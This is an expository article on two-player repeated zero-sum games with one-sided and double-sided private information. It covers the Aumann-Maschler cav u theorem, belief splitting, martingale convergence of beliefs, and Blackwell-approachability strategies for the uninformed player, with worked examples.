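# One-sided and double-sided private information in two-player dynamic games

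## What each player knows: one-sided and double-sided information

In a dynamic game, the players act more than once and can respond to what they have seen so far, and each player's result depends on what the others do. In many such games, one player knows something that another does not. For example, a firm knows its own costs better than a rival does, and a trader may have news about what an asset will finally be worth. In a two-player game, information is one-sided if one player always knows at least as much as the other, and double-sided if each player knows something the other does not. Game theorists also call these cases lack of information on one side and on both sides.

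The difference matters because players can usually see each other act. A player who acts on a secret risks revealing it, and in a long game the opponent has plenty of time to exploit it. With one-sided information only the informed player faces this risk, but with double-sided information both players do, and each must also work out the other's secret. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler began the theory in the 1960s, for games in which two players repeat the same interaction over many rounds and at least one of them does not know exactly which interaction it is.

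### How play unfolds

The standard model, as Renault sets it out in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, begins with a random draw of the state, which determines the payoffs. The state might be the quality of a good, for example. Both players know the probability of each state, and each then receives an initial signal that may reveal the drawn state fully, partly or not at all.

The game then proceeds in rounds. In each round the players choose their actions simultaneously, and the state and the two actions determine the payoffs. Each player then receives another signal about what happened. In the most common version this signal shows both actions, but it can show less. It need not show the payoffs. For example, traders who bargain over an asset may learn what it was worth only at the end. The state stays the same throughout.

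*Existence of the uniform value in repeated games* (Gensbittel, Oliu-Barton and Venel, 2013) defines a player's private history as the alternating sequence of the player's signals and actions, from the first signal to the one received just before the current choice. A strategy assigns an action, or a lottery over actions, to every possible private history.

### A test for one-sided information

In *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, Kartik and Nayyar (2019) let the information sets I₁(t) and I₂(t) contain everything players 1 and 2 know at round t. The common information is whatever both players know and know that both know. The rest of each set is that player's private information.

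Information is one-sided, with player 1 the better informed, exactly when I₂(t) ⊆ I₁(t) at every round t, so player 2 never has any private information. Information is double-sided when each player's set contains something the other's lacks. If the two sets always coincide, the players have symmetric information.

A player's information includes whatever that player can deduce. Li and Venel (2015), in *Recursive games*, therefore call player 1 more informed when player 1 can deduce player 2's signal from player 1's own signal. In their model, a player's signal also records that player's latest action, so to be more informed, player 1 must know what player 2 has done as well as what player 2 has seen.

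A seller who knows the quality of a good bargains over several rounds with a buyer who does not, and both see every offer and reply. The buyer's information set contains only those offers and replies, while the seller's also contains the quality. The information is one-sided because the seller's set contains the buyer's in every round. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2023) call this a nested information structure in *An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions*.

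If the same buyer commissions an appraisal and keeps the result secret, the information becomes double-sided. The seller still knows the quality, which the buyer does not, but the buyer knows the appraisal result, which the seller does not. This is true even if the appraiser finds nothing that the seller did not already know, because the seller does not know what the buyer now believes. A seller who cannot tell whether the buyer is optimistic or wary has a harder problem than one who can. If the appraiser sends the seller a copy, the seller's information again contains the buyer's.

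In a third case, both players observe the state, but one sees it in more detail. Suppose player 1 sees an exam mark out of 100 and player 2 sees only whether it is a pass or a fail. Player 1 knows the mark and the pass line, and so can compute what player 2 saw. Kartik and Nayyar note that the information is one-sided for any such "quantized" view of the state, as long as both players see all actions. This requires the coarse view to be a fixed function of the state. If a clerk sometimes reports a fail as a pass, player 1 can no longer be sure what player 2 was told, like the seller facing a secret appraisal.

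In the last case, player 1 sees the state perfectly but never sees player 2's actions. In round 1, player 1 knows the state and player 2 knows nothing, so containment holds. In round 2, player 2 remembers the action they took in round 1, which player 1 did not see and cannot deduce, since player 2 may have chosen it at random. So I₂(2) is not inside I₁(2). I₁(2) is not inside I₂(2) either, unless player 1 has already revealed the state. The game is therefore not one-sided, even though player 1 started with all the information.

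Being better informed at the start is a weaker condition than always being better informed. Information that is one-sided at first can become double-sided if player 2 takes actions that player 1 doesn't observe, or receives private news during play, such as an appraisal in round 5. The test therefore has to cover the whole course of play, not just the opening signals.

Hidden actions do not always cause problems, however. In *The value of Repeated Games with an informed controller* (2008), Renault assumes that player 1 can always deduce the state and player 2's signal, but not necessarily player 2's action. He also assumes that player 2's actions do not affect the next state or player 2's own next signal. Player 1 may then miss an action, but that action does not affect what player 2 believes about future states, and the main result still holds. Gensbittel and colleagues replace containment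 with conditions on beliefs. Player 1 must have the more accurate belief about the state, must be able to compute what player 2 thinks player 1 believes, and must control how that second belief evolves. The seller facing a secret appraisal has the more accurate belief but cannot compute the buyer's. Some games that fail the containment test meet these conditions, but the conditions also require control over beliefs, which the test does not.

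### Hidden facts, hidden moves and Harsanyi's types

The state is a hidden fact about the game, unlike an unseen action, which is a move within it. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players*, distinguished the two. In a game of incomplete information, players lack full knowledge of the rules, including each other's payoffs. In a game of imperfect information, they know the rules but not all the earlier moves, which include moves by chance.

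Game theorists already had methods for hidden moves, but hidden facts seemed much harder to analyze because they lead to an endless regress of beliefs. If two firms do not know each other's costs, firm 1's best price depends on what it expects firm 2's costs to be. It also depends on what firm 1 thinks firm 2 expects firm 1's costs to be, and so on.

Harsanyi's solution was to imagine a lottery before play begins. The lottery assigns each player a type, which covers everything the player knows privately, namely their own payoffs and their beliefs about the opponent. Each player learns only their own type, but everyone knows the odds of the lottery. In the example of the two firms, the lottery has four parts, two that determine each firm's costs and resources and two that determine how much each firm has found out about its rival. This turns uncertainty about the rules into uncertainty about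 a chance move, so the ordinary methods apply. The construction requires the players' beliefs to be mutually consistent, meaning that all of them could have come from the same lottery.

The repeated game already has this form, because the draw of the state and the initial signals is Harsanyi's lottery. The seller has one type for each quality, and the uninformed buyer has only one type.

### Learning from repeated play

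Chance draws the state only once, so every action that depends on the state gives more evidence about it. If chance instead drew a new state independently each round, past actions would carry no information about the current state, and an informed player could use their private information in each round without revealing anything about later states.

The probabilities a player assigns to the states before play are the prior, and those the player assigns after seeing some of the play are the posterior. Bayes' rule gives the posterior from the prior and the probability of what the player saw in each state. Suppose the buyer starts with a prior of ½ that the good is sound. A seller with a sound good offers a warranty with probability 0.9, and a seller with a faulty one does so with probability 0.3. The buyer sees a warranty with probability ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.6, and after seeing one believes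 the good is sound with probability 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. If the seller offers no warranty, which happens with probability 0.4, the posterior that the good is sound is 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125.

The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, which is the prior. Renault describes this as a property of all Bayesian learning about a fixed unknown, in which the expected value of tomorrow's belief is today's belief. The seller can spread out the buyer's beliefs, a technique called splitting, but cannot raise them on average. A seller who offers the warranty equally often in both states teaches the buyer nothing, and the posterior stays at 0.5.

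The buyer's calculation requires the figures 0.9 and 0.3, which are part of the seller's strategy. A player who sees the opponent's actions but does not know the opponent's strategy cannot calculate a posterior, so any defence that relies on posteriors also requires knowing that strategy.

### What a game is worth

Most of the theory concerns zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It is therefore enough to track player 1's payoff, which player 2 tries to minimize. Renault uses three well-known examples, each with two states, a and b. Player 1 learns the state and chooses a row, player 2 chooses a column, and both see the actions.

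| Game | Player 1's payoffs in state a | Player 1's payoffs in state b |
|---|---|---|
| A | top row 0, 0; bottom row 0, −1 | top row −1, 0; bottom row 0, 0 |
| B | top row 1, 0; bottom row 0, 0 | top row 0, 0; bottom row 0, 1 |
| C | top row 4, 0, 2; bottom row 4, 0, −2 | top row 0, 4, −2; bottom row 0, 4, 2 |

Suppose that neither player knows the state in Game B, that a and b are equally likely, and that there is one round. Both players then face the average payoffs, which are ½ and 0 in the top row and 0 and ½ in the bottom row. With a single fixed action, player 1 can guarantee only 0, and player 2 can only hold player 1's payoff to at most ½. Both can do better with a mixed strategy, which picks a plan of play at random. Player 1 can guarantee an average of ¼ by tossing a coin between the rows, and player 2 can hold player 1 to that average by tossing a coin between the columns, so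 the value of the game is ¼.

Every zero-sum game with finitely many actions and a fixed number of rounds T has a value in this sense, by the minmax theorem. Defining a value is harder when the players don't know how long the game will last. In that case, player 1 can guarantee a number v if, for any ε > 0, player 1 has a single strategy that earns an average of at least v − ε per round in every sufficiently long game, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 guarantees v in the same way, by holding the average to at most v + ε.

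The maxmin is the most that player 1 can guarantee, and the minmax is the least to which player 2 can hold player 1. If the two are equal, their common number is the uniform value. The limit value is a weaker notion: the number, if there is one, that the values of the T-round games approach as T grows. Whenever the uniform value exists, so does the limit value, and they agree. (Kartik and Nayyar speak of lower and upper values and let player 1 be the minimiser, so their formulas look reversed.)

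Strategies that guarantee a number in this sense are rules of thumb, suitable for players who do not know the length of the game or find it too much trouble to plan around. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, credit this justification to Aumann and Maschler. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan also show that a game may have no value even under one-sided information, because maxmin and minmax can differ when the payoff depends on the infinite course of play other than through the long-run average.

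### The functions cav and vex

Let p be the prior probability of state a, and let u(p), the non-revealing value, be the value of the one-round game in which neither player uses private information. In Game C, the expected payoff at prior p is 4p in the left column and 4(1 − p) in the middle column, whichever row player 1 picks. In the right column it is 4p − 2 in the top row and 2 − 4p in the bottom row. Player 1 therefore picks the row with the larger payoff in the right column, player 2 picks the column with the smallest payoff, and u(p) is the smallest of 4p, 4(1 − p) and |4p − 2|.

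Plotted against p from 0 to 1, the graph of u is shaped like the letter M. It rises from 0 to a height of 1 at p = ¼, drops back to 0 at p = ½, climbs to 1 again at p = ¾ and ends at 0. A string stretched tightly over the top follows the left leg up to the first peak, runs straight across to the second and comes down the right leg. The string traces cav u, the smallest concave function that nowhere falls below u, where concave means that the graph never dips below a straight line joining two of its points. A string pulled tight from underneath traces vex u, the largest convex function that nowhere rises above u. For the M, this is the horizontal line at 0.

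In Game B, u(p) = p(1 − p) is concave, so cav u equals u and vex u is 0. In Game A, u(p) = −p(1 − p) is convex, so vex u equals u and cav u is 0.

The value of cav u at p is the largest weighted average of u over points whose average, with the same weights, is p. In Game C at p = ½, for example, putting equal weight on ¼ and ¾ gives 1, although u(½) is 0. The value of vex u at p is the smallest such average. Player 1 wants to raise the average of u and player 2 wants to lower it. When both players have private information, each can spread the other's beliefs about that information over several points.

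## Using information without giving it away: the one-sided repeated game

Between 1965 and 1968, Aumann, Maschler and Richard Stearns studied arms-control negotiations for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. A country in such talks may not know what weapons the other side holds, and has to infer this from the other side's behavior. According to the background paper for Aumann's Nobel Prize (2005), the side with the secret must choose between using it for a quick gain, which risks exposing it, and concealing it to gain more later. The reports were not published until 1995. Sorin, in *Reviews and Comments*, recalls first seeing them as mysterious code numbers in another paper's references.

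The dilemma arises only because the state is hidden. Laraki and Sorin point out in *Advances in Zero-Sum Dynamic Games* that when two players repeat a zero-sum game they both know, the value and the optimal strategies are the same as in a single round.

### The model

The Aumann-Maschler model is the simplest one-sided case of the standard model. There are finitely many states, and each state k has a prior probability p(k) and its own payoff matrix. All the matrices have the same rows and columns. Only player 1 learns the state, but both players see the row and column chosen in each round. Player 2 does not see the payoff, which could reveal the state. Both players know the prior and all the matrices, and both care about the average payoff per round over a long game.

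Two plans for player 1 are easy to evaluate. The first is to play a non-revealing strategy throughout. The players then in effect repeat the average matrix, whose entries are the payoffs in the different states weighted by the prior, so player 1 can guarantee at most u(p) per round. The second is full revelation, in which player 1's opening move reveals the state and both players then know which game they are repeating. With two states, where p is again the probability of state a, full revelation guarantees p·u(1) + (1 − p)·u(0) in the long run.

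### Games A, B and C at even odds

In Game A, player 1's payoff is never above 0, and player 1 can get 0 in every round by playing Top in state a and Bottom in state b. Player 2 learns the state from the first move but cannot profit from it, because player 1's row pays 0 in both columns. Player 1 does worse by ignoring the state. If state a has prior probability p, the average matrix has −(1 − p) in the top left corner, −p in the bottom right corner and 0 elsewhere. Player 1's best strategy is then to play Top with probability p, which gives u(p) = −p(1 − p) against either column, or −¼ when p = ½.

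The same plan fails in Game B. Playing Top in state a and Bottom in state b earns an expected ½ in round 1, when player 2 can only guess the state. From round 2 on, player 2 knows the state and plays the column that contains only zeros, which is the right column in state a and the left column in state b. Player 1 therefore earns an expected ½ in total, however long the game lasts.

In a long Game B, player 1 earns more by ignoring the private information than by fully revealing it. The average matrix has p in the top left corner, 1 − p in the bottom right corner and 0 elsewhere. If player 1 plays Top with probability 1 − p, the expected payoff is p(1 − p) against either column, so u(p) = p(1 − p), or ¼ per round at even odds. At those odds, the total payoff equals that from full revelation after two rounds and is higher after that. If player 1 knows which round is the last, it is safe to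 use the information then, because player 2 has no later round in which to respond. This adds ¼ once, which has a negligible effect on the average payoff over a long game.

In Game C, player 1 earns nothing by either staying silent or fully revealing the state. If player 1 stays silent, player 2 plays the right column, where the payoffs of 2 and −2 average to 0 when the two states are equally likely. If player 1 reveals the state, player 2 plays the middle column in state a and the left column in state b, and the payoff is 0 in both.

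Renault describes a better strategy. Before round 1, player 1 picks a row at random, choosing Top with probability ¾ in state a and ¼ in state b, and then plays that row in every round. Both rows are equally likely overall, so player 2 assigns probability (½ × ¾) / ½ = ¾ to state a after seeing Top, and ¼ after seeing Bottom.

After player 2 sees Top, the left column gives player 1 an expected payoff of 4 × ¾ = 3. The middle column gives 4 × ¼ = 1, because player 1 gets nothing in state a but 4 in state b, which still has probability ¼. The right column gives 2 × ¾ − 2 × ¼ = 1. Player 2 therefore cannot hold player 1 below 1. The calculation after Bottom is symmetric, so player 1 guarantees 1 per round, averaged over the states. The payoff in a particular state can differ. If player 2 answers Top with the middle column, for example, player 1 gets 0 in state a and 4 in state b.

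| Game | Silence | Full revelation | Best long-run payoff | How player 1 gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −¼ | 0 | 0 | full revelation |
| B | ¼ | 0 | ¼ | silence |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | partial revelation |

The best payoff in Game A is 0, because the matrices contain no higher entry. We need a proof that ¼ and 1 are the best possible payoffs in the other two games, because player 1 has many other strategies, including ones that reveal information gradually.

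### The splitting lemma

Player 1 found the probabilities ¾ and ¼ in Game C by choosing the beliefs first and working backwards. The splitting lemma shows that this is always possible. Suppose the prior p is a weighted average of beliefs p₁, p₂, …, with positive weights λ₁, λ₂, … that add up to 1. Then player 1 can send signals so that signal s occurs with probability λₛ and moves player 2's belief to pₛ.

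The proof is a formula. In state k, player 1 sends signal s with probability

x(s | k) = λₛ pₛ(k) / p(k).

States with prior probability 0 never occur, so they do not matter. For every other state k, the probabilities x(s | k) add up to 1 over the signals, because the sum of λₛ pₛ(k) is p(k) by assumption. The overall probability of signal s is the sum of p(k) x(s | k) = λₛ pₛ(k) over the states, which is λₛ because the pₛ(k) add up to 1. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of state k after signal s is p(k) x(s | k) / λₛ = pₛ(k), as required.

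In Game C with a prior of 0.4 on state a, moving beliefs to ¾ or ¼ requires probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 respectively, since 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.4. By the formula, player 1 plays Top with probability 0.3 × 0.75 / 0.4 = 0.5625 in state a and 0.3 × 0.25 / 0.6 = 0.125 in state b, and still guarantees a payoff of 1.

Bayes' rule requires posteriors to average out to the prior. By the splitting lemma, that is the only restriction, so player 1 can produce any collection of posteriors that satisfies it.

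### From splitting to cav u

Player 1 can guarantee u(p) at any prior p by drawing a new action each round from the best mix for the average matrix. With splitting, Player 1 can guarantee cav u(p) by drawing a signal s as in the lemma and then playing the best mix for the average matrix at belief pₛ in every round.

Tomala (2021), in *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*, gives a short argument that player 1 can guarantee cav u(p) even though the rules provide no way to announce a signal. If player 2 heard signal s, which has probability λₛ, the belief would become pₛ and player 1 could guarantee u(pₛ). The average guarantee over the signals would be the sum of λₛ u(pₛ). In the original game, player 2 does not hear the signal and so has less information and can do no better. Player 1 can therefore still guarantee this average. Since cav u(p) is the largest such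 average over all ways of splitting p, this gives the guarantee of cav u(p).

The graph of u therefore shows how much player 1 should reveal. In Game A, u is convex and the string joins its two ends, so player 1 reveals everything, splitting the prior into the beliefs 0 and 1. In Game B, u is concave and the string lies along it, so player 1 cannot gain by revealing information.

In Game C, if the prior is between the peaks at ¼ and ¾, player 1 splits it so that player 2's belief moves to one of the peaks. If the prior is outside them, the string lies on the graph and player 1 should reveal nothing, which earns 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 at a prior of 0.2. Whether player 1 should reveal nothing or reveal partially can thus depend on player 2's initial belief, even when the matrices are the same.

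### Why beliefs settle down

The proof that player 1 cannot beat cav u must cover every strategy, including one that gradually reveals the state over thousands of rounds. It does so by tracking player 2's belief about the state.

Suppose player 2 knows player 1's strategy, and let pₜ(k) be the probability that player 2 assigns to state k after t rounds. In the next round, player 1 plays row i with probability x(i | k) if the state is k. Player 2 does not know the state, so she expects row i with the average probability x̄(i) = Σₖ pₜ(k) x(i | k). After seeing row i, she revises the probability of state k to pₜ(k) x(i | k) / x̄(i).

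The expected revised belief is the sum of these posteriors, each weighted by the probability x̄(i) of the row that leads to it. The x̄(i) cancels, which leaves pₜ(k) times the sum of x(i | k) over the rows. That sum is 1, so the expected next belief equals the present belief pₜ(k), which makes the sequence of beliefs a martingale. Player 2's moves don't affect this update, because player 2 chooses columns without knowing the state.

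A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must settle down over time. Let pₜ be the probability of state k in round t, and let Δ be its change by the next round. Then pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + Δ, and squaring gives pₜ₊₁² = pₜ² + 2pₜΔ + Δ². The expected value of Δ is 0 whatever has happened so far, so the middle term averages to 0. The expected squared change in a round is therefore E[pₜ₊₁²] − E[pₜ²].

When we add these differences over T rounds, all but the first and last terms cancel, so the total expected squared movement is E[p_T²] − p(k)². Since p_T lies between 0 and 1, p_T² is at most p_T, whose expected value is p(k). The total is therefore at most p(k) − p(k)² = p(k)(1 − p(k)).

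At even odds this budget is ¼, however many rounds the game lasts. Full revelation uses all of it at once, because the belief jumps from ½ to 0 or 1, and the square of that change is ¼. The split in Game C moves the belief by ¼, which uses 1/16 and leaves the rest unused.

The next step requires a bound on the size of the changes, not on their squares. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of T numbers is at most the square root of the average of their squares, so the expected size of the change in the probability of state k, averaged over T rounds, is at most √(p(k)(1 − p(k))) / √T. Player 1 can therefore spread the revelation over many rounds only by revealing very little in most of them.

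### The cav u theorem

Aumann and Maschler proved that the repeated game with prior p has a uniform value, equal to cav u(p). Player 1 can guarantee this value by splitting, so it remains to prove that it is also an upper bound. The version here follows Renault.

By the minmax theorem, the T-round game has the same value when player 2 replies to a strategy that player 1 has already disclosed. We can therefore bound the value by finding a good reply to each strategy that player 1 might use. In each round, player 2 computes the current belief pₜ and plays the best mix for the average matrix at that belief.

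If player 1 used the average mix x̄ in every state, this reply would hold the expected payoff of the round to at most u(pₜ). Player 1 can gain by using different mixes in different states, but the gain is at most M times the distance between each state's mix and x̄, averaged over the states. Here M is the largest payoff in absolute value, and the distance between two mixes is the sum of the absolute differences in their row probabilities.

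This average distance measures how much player 1 uses the information, and it equals the expected distance that player 2's belief moves in the same round, which measures how much player 1 reveals. When player 1 plays row i, player 2's probability of state k changes by pₜ(k)(x(i | k) − x̄(i)) / x̄(i). Player 1 plays row i with probability x̄(i), so for state k the row contributes pₜ(k) |x(i | k) − x̄(i)| to the expected movement and the same amount to the average distance between the mixes.

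The expected payoff in a round is thus at most the expected value of u(pₜ), plus M times the expected movement of the belief. Since u is never above cav u, u(pₜ) is at most cav u(pₜ). The beliefs average out to p, and cav u is concave, so the expected value of cav u(pₜ) is at most cav u(p). This is Jensen's inequality. Averaging over the T rounds and inserting the bound on movement gives, for the value v_T of the T-round game,

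cav u(p) ≤ v_T(p) ≤ cav u(p) + (M / √T) × the sum over states of √(p(k)(1 − p(k))).

With two equally likely states, the sum is 1, so the error is at most M / √T. In Game C, M is 4, so the value of the game with 10,000 rounds lies between 1 and 1.04. Player 1 can therefore gain at most 0.04 a round by releasing the secret slowly instead of choosing one row and playing it every round.

Player 2 can hold player 1 to cav u(p) without knowing how long the game will last. Player 2 plays an optimal strategy for the T-round game, for some large T, and restarts it every T rounds, ignoring all earlier play. Each block then begins with the original prior, so player 1 can average no more than v_T(p) in any block, which is arbitrarily close to cav u(p) when T is large enough. Both players can therefore guarantee cav u(p), up to any small error, which makes it the uniform value. The next section describes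 a more explicit strategy for player 2, which tracks payoffs instead of beliefs.

The error bound grows with the number of states. With d states, the sum in the formula can be as large as √(d − 1), which makes the bound useless if there are more states than rounds. Neyman (2012), in *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, replaced √(d − 1) with √(2 log d), using the natural logarithm. The proof uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of Player 2's belief about the state is at most log d at the start, and each movement of the belief uses up some of it.

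With 1,024 states and 10,000 rounds, the older bound on the error is about 0.32 times the largest payoff, and Neyman's is about 0.04 times. No general bound can shrink faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, because Shmuel Zamir had already found a game with an error of that order.

### What each assumption contributes

Because the state stays fixed, player 2's total learning has a limit. A changing state would keep giving player 1 new information to use.

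Player 2 learns about the state only from player 1's moves. Player 1's guarantee of u(p) depends on this, because the best mix for the average matrix secures that payoff only if player 2's column cannot vary with the state. In Game B, a player 2 who knew the state would always play the column of zeros in the true matrix, and player 1's coin toss would earn 0 instead of ¼.

Player 2 doesn't observe the payoffs. Observing them could reveal the state even if player 1's actions didn't. In Game B, a single payoff of 1 in the top left corner would prove that the state is a, even if player 1 chose rows by tossing a coin.

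Player 1 cannot use information without revealing it because player 2 observes the rows. If player 2 could not see the rows in Game B, player 1 could play Top in state a and Bottom in state b in every round, and player 2 would never learn anything. Player 1 would earn ½ per round at even odds, twice the payoff from revealing nothing in the standard game.

Aumann and Maschler covered such cases by letting each player see a signal that depends on the state and the moves. Sorin explains that "not using" information is then no longer the same as "not revealing" it, and that u should be defined by the second idea, as the value of a game in which player 1 may use the state in any way that teaches player 2 nothing. With that change the value is again cav u, although the error can shrink more slowly, with a bound of order log T divided by the cube root of T.

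The proof does not require player 1 to see the columns player 2 chooses. Player 1's best strategy is to split once and then repeat the same mix, whatever player 2 does. If player 2's moves were hidden, player 1 could still use this strategy and the upper bound would still apply, so the value would stay the same. This holds even though player 2 would then have a private history and the game would fail the containment test for one-sided information.

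Averaging over a long game makes the loss from any opening phase negligible. Results for long averages also extend to other ways of weighting the rounds, as long as the weights never increase over time and no single round counts for much. Such a weighted payoff is a mixture of plain averages over the first n rounds, with most of the weight on large n. A strategy that does well in every long enough game therefore does well under all these weightings, including discounting by a patient player. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, calls them impatient valuations. In zero-sum stochastic games, where the state is public and changes with the players' moves, Neyman shows that when a uniform value exists, near-optimal strategies can vary smoothly with the weights, so a small mistake about how a player values the future does little harm.

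### Payoffs other than long-run averages

Some goals are not averages of round-by-round payoffs. An investor may care about how much profits fluctuate as well as their average, and a research programme may succeed only if breakthroughs come more often than some threshold. In December 2025, Castellon Koltun and colleagues studied one-sided games with tail-measurable payoffs, which depend on the whole infinite course of play but do not change if the moves in finitely many rounds change. The long-run average is tail-measurable, but a discounted payoff is not, because every round affects it.

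In these games, u(p) is the value of the infinite game in which neither player knows the state. Castellon Koltun and colleagues prove that the maxmin is still cav u(p). Player 1 again needs to split only once, at the start. Releasing the information in stages would not help, because player 2 could wait until it was all out and then play well, and the waiting rounds would not affect the payoff.

The proof that player 1 cannot guarantee more again uses the fact that beliefs converge. Player 2 plays a near-optimal strategy for the game without information at the current belief. When the belief has moved noticeably, player 2 switches to a strategy suited to the new belief. Because the belief is a martingale, it converges, so with probability 1 player 2 switches only finitely many times. Only the last strategy affects the payoff. While player 2 uses it, the belief hardly moves, so player 1's play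 hardly depends on the state.

To follow this plan, player 2 must know player 1's strategy, because the beliefs depend on it. This caused no problem with long-run averages, because the minmax theorem applied to the T-round game and player 2 could repeat the resulting strategy in blocks of T rounds. A general tail-measurable payoff has no obvious T-round version, so this argument is unavailable, and the minmax can be higher than the maxmin.

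Castellon Koltun and colleagues show this with an example, adapted from a game by Rida Laraki, in which the players take turns choosing left or right forever. States 1 and 2 are equally likely, and only player 1 knows which is the true state. The payoffs to player 1 are as follows.

| Course of play | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 plays left infinitely often | −1 | 2 |
| Player 2 plays left finitely often, player 1 infinitely often | −2 | 1 |
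| Both play left finitely often | 0 | 0 |

The maxmin is ¼. Let p be the probability of state 1. Then u(p) is 1 − 3p up to p = ⅓, 0 from there to ⅔, and 2 − 3p after that. The smallest concave function above u falls in a straight line from 1 at p = 0 to 0 at p = ⅔, so it equals ¼ at p = ½. Player 1 achieves this by revealing state 2 half the time when it holds. Player 2 then learns that the state is 2 with probability ¼, and player 1 earns 1. Otherwise, with probability ¾, player 2's belief in state 1 rises to ⅔, and player 1 earns 0.

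The minmax is at least ½. Suppose player 1 knows player 2's strategy. Player 1 begins by playing right in both states, which reveals nothing, and waits until it is almost certain whether player 2 will keep playing left forever if player 1 keeps playing right. If so, player 1 keeps playing right and gets −1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, an average of ½. If not, player 1 keeps playing right in state 1 and gets 0, but switches to left for good in state 2. The switch reveals the state, but player 1 still gets 1 in state 2 if player 2 stops playing left, and 2 otherwise, so the average over the two states is at least ½.

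Neither player can therefore guarantee a good result without knowing the other's plan. Player 1 gets ¼ if player 1 has to commit first, and at least ½ if player 2 does. The gap remains if "infinitely often" is replaced by "in more than a tenth of that player's turns", which makes rare moves irrelevant, as they are for a long-run average. It is still not known which property of the long-run average ensures that the game has a value.

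## How the uninformed player defends, and how the advantage shrinks with time

The uninformed player can hold player 1 close to cav u(p) by replaying an optimal T-round strategy in blocks. This doesn't show what that strategy looks like, and for any chosen T the error is at least v_T(p) − cav u(p).

Player 2 cannot safely rely on posteriors, because they depend on player 1's strategy. Suppose that in Game B player 2 takes Top in round 1 as proof of state a and plays the right column from then on. In state b, player 1 can exploit this by playing Top once and then Bottom, which earns 1 in every later round. Player 2 needs a rule that works against every strategy, so the rule can depend only on the payoff matrices and past moves.

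### A tally for each state

Player 2 does not see the payoffs, but can work out what player 1's payoff in each round would have been in each state. In Game B, Top against Left gives player 1 a payoff of 1 in state a and 0 in state b, written as the vector (1, 0). Player 2 tracks the running average of these vectors and tries to keep each entry at or below a fixed target.

Kohlberg (1975), in *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information*, constructed such a strategy for player 2 using a theorem that David Blackwell proved in 1956 for games with vector payoffs. Renault takes the targets from the tangent to cav u at the prior p. With two states, this tangent is a line that touches cav u at p and lies on or above it everywhere else. Its height where state a has probability 1 is the target for state a, and its height where state a has probability 0 is the target for state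 b. The average of the targets, weighted by the prior, is then cav u(p).

In Game B at even odds, the tangent to p(1 − p) is a horizontal line at ¼, so both targets are ¼. At any prior p, the targets are (1 − p)² in state a and p² in state b. If p = 0.8, for example, player 2 allows player 1 0.04 in state a and 0.64 in state b, which averages to 0.16 when weighted by the prior.

In each round, player 2 compares the running averages with the targets:

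- If neither average is above its target, player 2 can play anything.
- If only the average for state a is too high, player 2 plays Right, which pays 0 in state a whatever player 1 does.
- If only the average for state b is too high, player 2 plays Left.
- If both are too high, player 2 plays Left with a probability equal to state b's share of the total excess.

Suppose the game opens with Top against Left. The averages are 1 and 0, so player 2 plays Right. If player 1 answers with Bottom, the averages become ½ and ½. Each is ¼ too high, so player 2 tosses a coin to choose between Left and Right. If the result is Left and player 1 plays Top, the averages are ⅔ and ⅓. The excesses are now 5/12 and 1/12, and player 2 plays Left with probability 1/6.

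The same method works in any one-sided game of this kind. Let q(k) be state k's share of the total excess. Player 2 treats q as a belief and plays the best mix for the average matrix at q. In Game C at even odds, where both targets are 1, this means playing Left if state a's share is at most ¼, Middle if it is at least ¾, and Right in between, so Player 2 doesn't need to randomise.

### Why the tally works

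Blackwell asked when a player can force the average vector towards a target set, and called such a set approachable. His condition concerns an average z that lies outside the set, and the point z′ of the set nearest to it. The player needs a mix for which the expected vector of the next round lies on the far side of the line through z′ perpendicular to the step from z to z′, whatever the opponent does. (With more than two states, the line becomes a plane.)

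For a set defined by one upper limit per state, the step from z′ to z consists of the excesses over those limits. The condition therefore requires the next payoff, weighted by the shares q, to be at most the targets weighted by q. The weighted payoff is the payoff in the average matrix at q, which player 2's best mix keeps at or below u(q). The weighted targets equal the tangent's value at q, which is at least cav u(q) and therefore at least u(q), so the condition holds.

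The distance then shrinks for the same reason that beliefs settle down. Let the total distance be the distance from the average to the set, multiplied by the number of rounds played so far. When the next round adds a vector, the square of the total distance changes by a cross term and a squared term. Blackwell's condition makes the expected cross term zero or negative. The squared term averages at most (2M)², where M is now the greatest length of any payoff vector. After T rounds the squared total distance is therefore at most 4M²T on average, and dividing by T² and taking the square root gives an expected distance of at most 2M/√T.

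In Game B, M is 1, so after 10,000 rounds player 1's expected average is at most 0.27 in each state. The error keeps falling as play goes on, and player 2 never has to choose a block length. The prior only determines which limits player 2 chooses. Those limits hold in each state separately, so they remain valid even if the prior is wrong.

If the target set is closed and also convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, Blackwell's condition has a simpler equivalent. For every mix that player 1 might use, player 2 must have a reply whose expected vector lies in the set. So if player 2 can reply well to each known mix, there is also a single strategy that works even when player 2 knows nothing about player 1's plan.

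### Games with a known last round

In a game of fixed length, steering towards long-run targets is generally not optimal, because player 1 can use the secret more freely near the end. The value of such a game satisfies a recursive formula, which Renault writes in terms of averages. For the total over T + 1 rounds it reads

(T + 1) v_{T+1}(p) = max over x, min over y of [ G(p, x, y) + T × Σᵢ x̄(i) v_T(pᵢ) ].

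Here x gives player 1's mix in each state, and y is player 2's mix. G(p, x, y) is the expected payoff of the first round, x̄(i) is the overall probability of row i, and pᵢ is the posterior after that row. The total is the first payoff plus the value of the remaining T rounds at pᵢ.

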